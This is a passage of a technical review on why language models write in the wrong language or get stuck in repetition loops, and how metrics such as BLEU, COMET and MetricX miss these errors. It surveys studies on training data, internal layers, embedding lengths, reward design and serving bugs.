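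Loops were rare but greatly lowered the scores of the translations they affected. A looping translation scored about 50% less than a regular one from English to German, and 83% to 93% less in the other directions. The overall score was still only 0.2 to 1.7 points below the score for regular translations. This gap is larger than the number of loops alone would suggest. If BLEU were a simple average over outputs, the loops from English to German would have lowered the score by about 0.2 points, but the difference was 0.9. This is probably because each loop filled 400 tokens and so added many unmatched sequences to the totals.

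Some of these scores come from very few outputs. For German to English, the BLEU of 6.10 for loops comes from about five outputs, and the 23.23 for wrong-language output comes from twelve. Text that was really in German could hardly score 23 against an English reference, so Polyglot probably mislabelled some English outputs, or some outputs were only partly German.

It would be easy to read the last column as the score of a repaired system, but it isn't quite that. The regular group leaves out the texts on which the model failed, and those may be harder or easier to translate than the rest. If they are harder, a system that always wrote German would score below 21.86, and if they are easier, above it. The one-shot prompt, with which the model seldom used the wrong language, brought the overall English-to-German score to 24.97. That doesn't settle the question either, because a worked example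 may also improve translations that were already in German. (The team's tests of five-shot prompts, fine-tuning and model edits come up in later sections.)

The size of the loss also depends on the prompt and the model. With five other wordings of the zero-shot prompt, the wrong-language rate for English to Chinese ranged from 29% to 99%, while the share of translations with repetition loops in the matching one-shot tests stayed between 1.3% and 1.6%. The larger LLaMA2-13B used the wrong language in 14.7% of its zero-shot translations from English to German, and its overall BLEU was 23.55. Its published wrong-language rates are 15.1% for Chinese to English and 3.0% for English to Chinese. Both these rates and the BLEU scores reverse the 7B pattern, so the column labels are probably swapped.

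The loss should be much smaller with current models and well-supported languages than with LLaMA2, which dates from 2023. At a wrong-language rate of 0.5%, close to what Qian and Scherrer found for Gemma 3 27B, a BLEU score of 30 would fall by about 0.15 points.

Models still often write in the wrong language when they translate into languages they had little training in. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English into about 100 languages. Tower-Plus-9B wrote in the requested language only 62% of the time, and Aya-Expanse-8B 75%. Both were built for about two dozen languages. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, which was built to cover many languages, reached 90%.

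### Why neural scores can miss the error

Wang and colleagues also reported COMET scores. From the zero-shot to the one-shot prompt, BLEU from English to German almost doubled, from 12.61 to 24.97, while COMET rose from 0.611 to 0.728. Part of this difference comes from COMET's scale, because very bad translations don't score near zero. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a file of empty lines as a translation of the English-to-German test from the same competition, and it got 0.335. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source got 0.373.

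By a rough calculation, the wrong-language outputs scored well above both. The COMET score for a test set is an average over its outputs. If the zero-shot outputs in German scored no better on average than the one-shot ones, the wrong-language outputs must have averaged at least 0.47. In that case, an untranslated English text would have scored higher than an unrelated sentence in German.

Zouhar and colleagues tested wrong-language output directly. They took one online system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored each set against the references for the other two languages:

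| Output | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentences in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

A system that answered every request for Ukrainian in Russian would lose only 0.025 points. Scoring the same English-to-German translations with an outdated version of the COMET software lowered their score by 0.041. Output in Chinese lowered scores much more, but it still scored higher than unrelated sentences in the right language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) noted the same weakness when its models answered in Russian instead of Ukrainian.

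In these tests COMET had a reference in the right language. Quality estimation uses only the source and the output, so it has no information about which language the user wanted, and an accurate translation into the wrong language can score well. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean output scored 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET without a reference. A Chinese output that contained the whole translation twice, with the words "Chinese translation" in between, scored 89.97.

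MetricX had the same gap when the researchers used it without a reference translation. In an English-to-Spanish task, it gave a Portuguese output an error score of 1.85 out of 25, better than the 3.11 it gave a Spanish output that added information. It gave an error score of 0.66 to an output that paraphrased an English sentence in English instead of translating it into Chinese. The researchers picked these cases to show the weakness, so they give little evidence of how often it matters.

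*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The study had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs under several prompts. For each document, a program ranked all the candidate translations by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identifier then labelled 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145.

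Most of the errors were in translations into languages with a larger neighbour. Of the 198 translations chosen for Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian, which is unrelated to Kazakh. Better models would not necessarily solve this, because a single good Russian translation among the candidates would score higher than a mediocre Kazakh one.

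Repetition is a separate weakness that developers have partly fixed. Juraska and colleagues built test pairs of a translation and the same translation written twice in a row. With a reference available, the 2023 version of MetricX gave the doubled text the worse score in only 38% of pairs, compared with about 99% for the 2024 version. They built no examples of wrong-language output. The fix also doesn't cover every kind of repetition, since a 2024 version of MetricX gave the doubled Chinese translation about gymnastics an error score of only 2.91. Liu and colleagues suspect that the second copy acts as the reference when none is provided, because the training data for MetricX and xCOMET included examples that joined the output and the reference in a single input. Neither test used a real loop with dozens of repetitions.

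### Repairing the scores

The most direct fix is to run language identification on every output and give the minimum score to any in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving both these outputs and empty ones a COMET score of 0. Suppose a system writes Russian in 10% of its Ukrainian translations and otherwise scores 0.832. Its COMET score would fall only to about 0.830 without the correction, but to about 0.749 with it. The same rule would lower the zero-shot English-to-German score from 0.61 to about 0.40 at most. Liu and colleagues apply this rule in their evaluation and mark the corrected scores with an asterisk, as in xCOMET*.

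Kanojia and colleagues used a softer version to choose among candidates. They expressed each candidate's MetricX score as its distance from the average for that document, in standard deviations. If the identifier detected the wrong language, they subtracted three times its confidence, a number from 0 to 1. For example, a candidate wrongly written in Russian and identified with 95% confidence would drop from 1.5 standard deviations above the average to 1.35 below it. This removed every translation detected as being in the wrong language. Without the penalty, the selected translations included 162 such documents and the average MetricX score improved by 0.05, so by that measure the wrong-language texts were marginally better.

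Such a rule depends on the accuracy of the language identifier. It also penalized correct Indonesian translations that the identifier misclassified as Malay. Some languages have no suitable identifier. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) lists 35 languages that its version of COMET could score, but the language detector reliably covered only 27 of them, excluding languages such as Hausa, Somali, Serbian and Norwegian.

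Zouhar and colleagues also advise reporting BLEU or chrF alongside COMET. If BLEU falls sharply while COMET barely changes, the output may well be in the wrong language, though a free but correct translation can produce a milder version of the same pattern. BLEU and chrF need a reference translation, so they can't be used where researchers chose quality estimation because they had no reference. They are also worse at detecting wrong-language output when the two languages are closely related and share many words and letter sequences.

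Reporting the error rate itself is also useful, as Wang and colleagues do for both errors. Schmidtová and colleagues give the share of outputs in the target language and use chrF alongside COMET. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) calculates an off-target rate by subtracting the identifier's probability for the target language from 1 and averaging over all sentences. Tower-7B's rate was 2.46% for Chinese and 10.41% for Czech. The Czech figure doesn't mean that one sentence in ten was in the wrong language, because the rate would be 10% without a single error if the identifier gave every correct Czech sentence a 90% probability of being Czech and 10% of being Slovak.

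Loops need a rate of their own, since they can pass a language check and quality estimation doesn't reliably penalise repetition.

### Reading published comparisons

A COMET score without a language check is least reliable when a related or neighbouring language is more widely used than the target language, as with Ukrainian, Belarusian or Kazakh, and when a model is working outside the languages it was built for. In such cases, a system that often outputs Russian can score higher than one that writes imperfect Ukrainian. Comparisons that use only quality estimation, which scores translations without a reference, are even less reliable, especially if the developers used the same score to choose outputs or train their model. For translation into German or Chinese by a current leading model, wrong-language output is probably too rare to change a ranking.

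The same problem affects studies of remedies. A method that brings outputs back into the right language can raise BLEU a lot but COMET only modestly, as the change from zero-shot to one-shot prompts did. With related languages, COMET may barely rise. In such cases, the error rate before and after is a better measure of success.

Comparing COMET scores across papers is risky. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found at least 50 that reported COMET scores without saying which version they had used. Average human ratings in COMET's training data also differ widely by language pair, from 0.51 (German to Czech) to 0.91 (Hindi to Bengali), so a score of 0.80 in one direction may not mean better translation than 0.75 in another. An average over many directions can also hide one in which a model mostly wrote the wrong language.

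## Why does a model write in the wrong language?

Different kinds of wrong-language output have different causes. When a model answers a Korean question entirely in English, the cause is probably its training data. A single Chinese word in a Hebrew sentence may come from two tokens having nearly equal probability, or even from a fault in the software that runs the model.

### Unbalanced training data

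Researchers first studied the problem in translation systems that learned only from texts paired with English. A tag on each sentence named the output language. If every Spanish sentence in the training data comes with an English translation, a system can fit the data either by following the tag or by writing English whenever the source is Spanish. The two rules give different results only when someone asks for a pair missing from the training data, such as Spanish to French.

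In *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used mutual information to measure how far a system had learned the second rule. Mutual information compares how often a source language and an output language occur together with how often they would by chance. If a quarter of the sources are Spanish and a quarter of the outputs are English, chance predicts that 1/16 of the translations go from Spanish to English. If the real share is 1/8, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. With no link, the logarithm would be 0.

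The team trained systems on European Parliament texts that paired English with French, German and Spanish. When mutual information rose, scores on unseen pairs fell, sometimes while scores on the trained pairs were still improving. To test whether the link was the cause, the researchers weakened it by either training the output half of the network for a while without source text or adding machine translations for the missing pairs. This raised BLEU on unseen pairs by 4 to 22 points.

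Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in 2020 with their 100-language system, trained on 55 million sentence pairs, all with English on one side. When it translated directly between languages such as Arabic, Dutch and Russian, only 36% of its output was in the right language. Translating through English raised this to 85%. A network four times as deep, with added language-specific parts, reached only 48%. The original network reached 86% after further training on the missing pairs, using source sentences it had generated itself. The lack of examples therefore mattered much more than the size of the model.

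General-purpose models also learn from lopsided data, although they aren't trained on a fixed set of language pairs. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that LLaMA2-7B used the wrong language far more often when translating from English to German than from German to English.

Some evidence also suggests that training a model on more text in one language makes it more likely to use that language where it doesn't belong. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five models on either 50,000 or 100,000 Korean examples, along with English and other data, and counted Korean characters in answers that should have had none. All five models made this error more often after training on the larger set. The rate rose from 1.06% to 3.45% for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.25% to 0.43% for Qwen3-8B. The larger set also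 contained more English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Korean text. The same comparison with Russian showed no consistent pattern.

Scarce data also hurts translation quality. Qian and Scherrer estimated the share of a model's vocabulary that each language uses, which was 1.63% for Arabic in one small Qwen3 model. Translations tended to score worse on COMET when this share was low, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 for 14 of 15 model settings. This is at best indirect evidence about wrong-language output, because they didn't relate the share to it.

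The prompt can also pull a model towards another language. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports a test that added irrelevant Hindi text to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B then used Hindi's script in 58.2% of its answers, while four other models did so in 1.2% or less. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 29 points, although some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct answers in Hindi. One of the other four models was the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so the weakness isn't common to the whole Llama family.

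Oh and colleagues distinguish ignoring a clear instruction from wrongly guessing a target language that the user never stated.

Unbalanced training data can explain why a model tends to write in English or Chinese, but not why the same model answers one Turkish question in Turkish and the next in English.

### A late switch out of English

A model that learned mostly from English may do much of its internal work in a form close to English and switch to the target language only in its last layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for this in Llama 2 with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there.

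One of their prompts listed four French words with Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) with the translation missing. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only in the last few layers. The researchers think the middle layers represent an abstract concept that happens to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and they don't conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Their prompts had obvious one-word answers, and they didn't study cases where the model failed to switch to Chinese.

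Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied wrong-language answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*. They ran Llama 3 8B on the Language Confusion Benchmark's monolingual prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish, and looked at the ten most likely tokens in each layer just before the confusion point. When an answer stayed in the right language, tokens in that language overtook English ones in the last few layers, but English tokens stayed ahead when it didn't.

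The comparison has a built-in limit. The researchers sorted the answers by what the model finally wrote, so the two groups had to differ in the last layer. The informative part is that they differed so late. The team also scored neurons by how much each one directly raised the probability of the wrong-language token, and found most of the important ones in the last layers. This score leaves out the effect that an early neuron has through later layers, so it probably understates the role of early layers. (Later sections cover attempts to edit such neurons.)

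Their other experiment is stronger evidence that a single token matters. At each confusion point, they replaced the wrong token with the one chosen by a version of Llama 3 8B that had further training in many languages, then let the original model continue by itself. The share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so replacing one token prevented about half of the failures. The share rose from 28% to 79% in Russian, but only from 23% to 45% in Korean. The multilingual version reached 96.8% when it wrote the whole answer.

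A failure at a late step could also explain poor output in languages with little training data. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models translate single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to check whether any layer before the last had found the right word in any language except the source. When one had but the final translation was wrong, they attributed the failure to the step into the target language.

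Llama 3.1 8B translated about 35 of every 100 words correctly. For roughly 39 more, an earlier layer had the right concept but the final layer didn't, and for the other 26 no layer had it. Losing the concept by the final layer accounted for 59% of this model's failures on average, and 91% from Spanish to Marathi. For Aya-23-8B, the average was 50%. Aya did especially badly from Telugu, where it usually failed to find the right concept at any layer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama, tested on four language pairs, found the right concept about as often as the 8B model and lost it less often at the end.

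The study also suggests that models don't work only in English. English made up 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya. Most of the others were in languages with plenty of training data.

The test is somewhat biased towards the hypothesis, because an earlier layer could succeed by producing a correct word in any of dozens of languages, while the last layer had to produce it in one particular language. The researchers acknowledge that the test covers only single words. When the late step fails, the output isn't always English. For Marathi, the correct words in other languages disappeared in the last layers, but correct Marathi words didn't replace them. The hypothesis therefore explains bad Marathi better than it explains an English answer to a Marathi question.

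### Near misses in the token ranking

At a confusion point, a token in the right language is usually still among the top candidates. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Language Confusion Gate, examined the confusion points of Qwen3-8B on FLORES-NO-LATIN. The wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74% of cases, and a right-language token ranked in the top three in 99.29%. These percentages match 80 and 140 out of 141, so the sample may well have been only 141 cases.

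In the cases where the wrong-language token ranked first, always choosing the most likely token would still produce the error. In the other 43%, the error depended on random sampling. A right-language token in the top three isn't necessarily the right word, so the ranking shows that the model could have continued in the right language, but not that it could have translated correctly.

If random sampling contributes to wrong-language output, higher temperatures should produce more of it. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) had OLMo2, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer Korean prompts at three temperatures. They counted a sentence as Korean if at least 90% of its tokens were Korean. The average share of Korean sentences was 94% at 0.7, 87% at 1.0 and 30% at 1.2. At 1.2, the text may also have been breaking down in other ways.

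Zhang and colleagues trace some near misses to the way a model computes logits. At each step, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers, h. Every token i in the vocabulary has a fixed list of its own, eᵢ, called its output embedding. The logit is the dot product of the two lists, which depends on their lengths and on the angle between them:

uᵢ = h · eᵢ = |h| × |eᵢ| × cos(h, eᵢ)

The length |h| is the same for every token at a given step, so it can't change the ranking. The cosine measures how well a token fits the current state, but it is multiplied by the length of the token's embedding, |eᵢ|, which does not depend on the current sentence.

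Suppose |h| is 10. A suitable Hebrew token has an embedding of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50, so its logit is 5.0. A Chinese token fits less well, with a cosine of 0.42, but its embedding has a length of 1.3, so its logit is 5.46. If these were the only candidates, the Chinese token would have a probability of 61% at a temperature of 1. Dividing each logit by the embedding length gives 5.0 and 4.2, which raises the Hebrew token's probability to 69%. A longer embedding raises the logit when the cosine is positive and lowers it when the cosine is negative.

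The team then checked which tokens have long embeddings. They took the longest 5% in each model's vocabulary and calculated what share of each group's tokens fell into that set. If length were unrelated to language, every figure would be close to 5%:

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61% | 10.74% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50% | 6.52% | 0.07% |
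| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95% | 4.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04% | 0.94% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers call the last group "low-resource", but it contains every token that isn't Latin, Chinese, Japanese or a symbol, so it also includes Russian, Arabic and Korean. In Qwen3-8B, about 27 of the group's 19,257 tokens are among the longest.

The figures for Chinese and Japanese fit the error rates on the same test fairly well. Qwen3-8B wrote stray Chinese and Japanese characters most often, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and then Gemma 3 12B, the same order as in the table. The explanation doesn't work for Latin letters. Gemma has a slightly larger share of long Latin embeddings than Qwen3-8B, yet Qwen's translations contained stray Latin letters about twelve times as often. GPT-OSS has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among those with its longest embeddings, but it still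 wrote some Chinese and Japanese characters in its answers to programming problems.

Zhang and colleagues themselves say that embedding length accounts for only some errors. It can't explain a mix-up between English and Chinese when both have long embeddings, or between two languages that both have short ones. Embedding lengths are also fixed after training, so they can't explain why the model switches at one word and not at the word before.

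### Language features that rise before a switch

A cause that changes from token to token could explain the timing. Deng and colleagues looked for one with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They subtracted each feature's average activation on other languages from its average on Chinese text, and took the features with the largest difference as the most specific to Chinese.

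The researchers then collected answers in which five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models had wrongly used Chinese. The error was most common in Thai and Arabic answers. On average, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens before the first Chinese one.

To test whether the feature contributed to the switch, they subtracted it from the model's internal state:

x′ = x − λd

Here x is the state in the last layer at the token just before the switch, d is the direction of the feature, and λ sets how much of the feature to remove. Removing more of the Chinese feature led to fewer switches to Chinese. Removing the English feature had little effect, so disturbing the state was not enough by itself to prevent the error.

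*Qwen-Scope* presents the same two findings, but it isn't an independent confirmation, because it draws on the work of Deng and colleagues and comes from the same company, Alibaba. It adds an example in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. To look for the cause, the researchers ranked the model's features by activation strength. One strongly active feature represented Chinese, and when they suppressed it, the model answered in English. This is a single case that they chose as an illustration.

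The rise alone is weaker evidence than the removal test. The state just before the first Chinese token produces that token, so a strong Chinese feature there is close to a restatement of the error. The gradual rise over earlier tokens is more informative, but the averages come only from answers that switched. Designing a warning system would also require measuring how often the feature rises without a switch.

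Preventing most switches also took a large subtraction in the last layer. Deng and colleagues believe this is because the language features are already present in earlier layers, which the subtraction doesn't change. Nie and colleagues instead place the failure in the last few layers. The two groups studied different errors, stray Chinese in one case and mostly English answers from Llama 3 in the other, so both may be right. Neither group explains what makes the language feature rise.

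### What training rewards and penalizes

Lee and colleagues suggest that models mix languages because ordinary training never explicitly penalizes it. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Raising p lowers the probability of all other tokens, including those in the wrong language. But in a Korean answer, an English word gets no larger penalty than an acceptable Korean synonym with the same probability. The training examples also contain only good answers, so none shows a drift into English marked as bad.

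To test the idea, the team tracked the loss of two small model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, during their initial training. They measured it on Korean answers and on versions of those answers with English or Chinese words mixed in. The loss fell steadily on both kinds of text, which the researchers read as a sign that the models weren't learning to avoid mixed text. But a model that gets better at Korean and English will also get better at predicting mixed text, and it could still prefer the pure version.

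Their fine-tuning results also weaken the argument. A method that explicitly penalizes mixed answers made the models almost perfectly consistent, but ordinary fine-tuning on Korean answers did nearly as well. Similarly, the multilingual version of Llama 3 8B in the study by Nie and colleagues owed its 96.8% to ordinary instruction tuning. Good examples in the right language are apparently enough to fix most of the large failures. The missing penalty may matter more for the rare errors that remain, such as the stray Chinese in about 0.5% to 1.2% of answers from the fine-tuned models of Deng and colleagues. (How well each training method works is the subject of a later section.)

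Reinforcement learning penalizes bad answers, but the reward may not depend on which language the model writes in. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward depended on a correct final answer and the required format. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training data, which contained many languages, especially English and Chinese.

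For the next version, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. Its effect depends on how an answer compares with others to the same question. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Answers with a positive score become more likely.

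Take a group of four, with one point for a correct answer and the same format reward for all:

| Answer | Result without the language reward | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | +1.00 | +1.31 |
| Correct, 70% in English | +1.00 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, all in English | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Wrong, all in English | −1.00 | −0.97 |

Without the language reward, training reinforces the mixed-language answer as strongly as the English one. With the reward, training still reinforces the mixed-language answer, but less. If mixing languages helps a model reach correct answers even slightly, rewarding only correctness will make mixing more common.

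DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The drop is consistent with mixing languages being useful, but any extra training goal might slightly lower performance. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Language Confusion Gate, favour the explanation that mixing is useful and cite work showing that models reason worse in low-resource languages.

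A model that mixes languages in its reasoning can still answer in a single language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* measures the reasoning and the answer separately because a model may reason in one language and answer in another. Reasoning also doesn't raise the wrong-language rate of every model, as the earlier figures for Qwen3 showed.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

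A model can also produce the wrong language when nothing about the model has changed. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on some of the servers that run its Claude models. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains that a speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, such as the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of a sentence. The same fault caused obvious syntax errors in code.

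It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company said only "a small subset of users" saw such characters, but gave no percentage. It has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Another bug in the same period affected the step that picks the most likely tokens. The software used a faster, approximate method that sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but didn't connect it with wrong-language output. The same bug could plausibly cause such output in a model like Qwen3-8B, where tokens from two languages often rank next to each other.

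A serving fault looks different from a weakness in the model. The errors start on a particular date and may affect only some platforms. Versions of Claude on other companies' platforms didn't have the stray characters, for example. Other errors may appear at the same time, as the syntax errors did. Researchers who test a commercial model over the internet measure the model and its serving software together, so they can't tell from a single round of tests which one caused a stray character.

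## Why does a model get stuck repeating itself?

Repeated text is easy to predict. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and after enough copies the alternatives are so improbable that the model rarely leaves the loop. Several groups have measured this effect and agree on it, but they disagree about how the first few copies arise. The cause probably differs between kinds of loop.

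### Each copy makes the next likelier

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Their model was about the size of GPT-2 Large and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each sequence up to 100 times and recording the probability of every token in every copy.

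In all three groups, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The effect occurred even with random strings, so the text doesn't have to make sense. It was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with.

Chen and Wang extended the measurement to 200 copies and eleven newer models, using English and Chinese sentences. After one copy, the typical token already had a probability above 90% in every model. After 200 copies, the chance of a different token at a typical position was about 1 in 400 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1 in 66 million in Gemma 2 9B.

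A loop only continues if the model repeats every token in it, so the chance of one more copy is the product of the token probabilities. For a ten-token phrase with 90% at each step, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per token it is 90%, and at 99.9% it is 99%. Some tokens lag behind the typical one. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before every token had reached 90% in half of the sentences. (A later section explains how sampling rules can then make escape impossible.)

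Both teams put the repetitions into the context themselves, so their curves show what happens after a loop has begun, not how often a model starts one.

### How the copying works

Researchers usually attribute the rise to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After "bis Freitag gesperrt, bis", such a head would find the earlier "bis" and favour "Freitag". This copying is useful in ordinary text, where names and technical terms recur. Chen and Wang mention this explanation but don't test it.

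*LoopGuard* offers a reason why loops are so stable. In many models, an attention score depends on the content of two tokens and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. If the text repeats every seven tokens, each step has almost the same tokens at the same distances as the step seven tokens earlier. The scores are then almost the same, so the model tends to produce the same next token. This derivation assumes the text is already repeating and attention has narrowed to the most recent part, so it can't explain how the loop started.

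The software that runs the model can make repetition worse. To save memory, some programs discard the stored data for earlier tokens that receive little attention. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so the program keeps their data and discards the data for more varied text that might have helped the model break the loop.

### Likely text and common words

Holtzman and colleagues attributed repetition to the decoding rule. The most probable long texts, which beam search favours, are generic and repetitive, whereas human writing mixes likely words with unlikely ones. Xu and colleagues' results help explain how decoding leads to repetition, because always choosing likely tokens produces high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly. Decoding can't be the whole cause, since the models that Chen and Wang tested also looped with the sampling settings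 their developers recommended.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, traced loops to language itself. They simplified the model so that each word depends only on the word before it. In that simplified model, a word has high inflow if many other words lead to it with high probability, and text can easily return to such a word. Here is an invented example with four words:

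| Current word | Next word |
|---|---|
| I | think 40%, know 30%, hope 20%, end of text 10% |
| think, know or hope | I 60%, end of text 40% |

The inflow of "I" is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. After an "I", the chance that "I" appears again two words later is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, which gives text like "I think I hope I think I".

The researchers measure the tendency to repeat with this sum over all loop lengths k:

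R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

B is the matrix of next-word probabilities, leaving out the end of the text. The number of words is n, and ζ is the share of entries in B that aren't zero, so ζn is the average number of possible next words. The trace, tr, adds up the chances of returning to the starting word, and the exponent 2k means going around a loop of k words twice. In the example, ζn is 1.5 and R is 1.125. Fu and colleagues call R the average repetition probability, but it can exceed 1. If the three verbs led to "I" only 30% of the time, R would fall to 0.44. With greedy decoding, "I" always leads to "think" and "think" always leads back to "I", so the text never ends and R is infinite.

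The simplification leaves out the effect Xu and colleagues measured, in which a word's probability depends on how often a whole sentence has already appeared. Fu and colleagues prove that their result still roughly holds if the next-word probabilities change little from step to step, but in a loop these probabilities change a great deal. The analysis therefore explains how text returns to a word better than it explains why the text stays in the loop.

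### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models repeat themselves because their training text contains repetition. They measured repetition as the share of a text's two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. "I think I think I" contains four such sequences, and the last two repeat the first two, so its score is 50%.

The researchers used five text collections, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and court opinions. They sorted the text in each by how repetitive it was, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. With greedy decoding, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and the output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training data.

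The six parts may also have differed in subject or format, so to isolate the effect of repetition, the team trained models on complete collections but randomly hid repeated words from the attention mechanism. The models then couldn't rely on those words to predict the next one. On Wikipedia text, this cut the output's repetition score from 47.1% to 9.8%, compared with 3.6% for human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced the score only to 38.3%.

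The treated model also became worse at predicting real text, which suggests that copying is partly a useful skill. In another test, hiding the earlier mention of a topic-related word made its next mention noticeably less predictable. These results may explain why models loop even though only 0.02% of the sentences in Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia collection immediately repeat the one before. A model can hardly learn sentence loops by imitating such text, but it could learn to reuse names and topic words and then extend that reuse to whole sentences.

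Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three sets of instructions and answers. Alpaca is a public set of this kind, and the team built the other from Wikipedia text:

| Fine-tuning data | Repetition in the data | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

This fits their argument, though the two sources differ in more than repetition. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

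Li and colleagues go further and claim that repetition in the data also underlies rival explanations. Their evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues reduced loops by merging high-inflow word pairs such as "involved in" into single units. Li and colleagues found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated worked about as well, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs didn't help. But both successful versions lowered repetition only from 47% to between 42% and 44%.

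The claim looks weaker for ScaleGrad, a training method that discourages words already present in the context. It cut repetition to 12.5% when applied to all such words, to 17.5% when applied only to repeated ones, and to 23.0% when applied to an equally large random selection. Li and colleagues describe the random version as ineffective, but it cut repetition to less than half the original level and achieved most of the improvement.

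### Data or network?

Li and colleagues changed the training data and measured the result, which is strong evidence that data matters, but they trained only a few kinds of model. Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing, independently trained models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.

Vera Zúñiga ran a test on 17 models, starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, the model saw only the last two tokens, and the test added the most likely next one. Some runs ended with one token repeating forever, such as a line break. In eight of the models, at least 30% of runs ended this way, and at least 30% of all runs ended on the same token.

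Four of the small models were about the same size and were trained on the same text collection, The Pile. Pythia-160M got stuck on one token in 43% of runs, GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, and RWKV and Mamba in none. Larger Pythia models also got stuck often, and larger GPT-Neo models rarely did. Most models in both families tended to produce a line break, but a line break led to another one only in Pythia.

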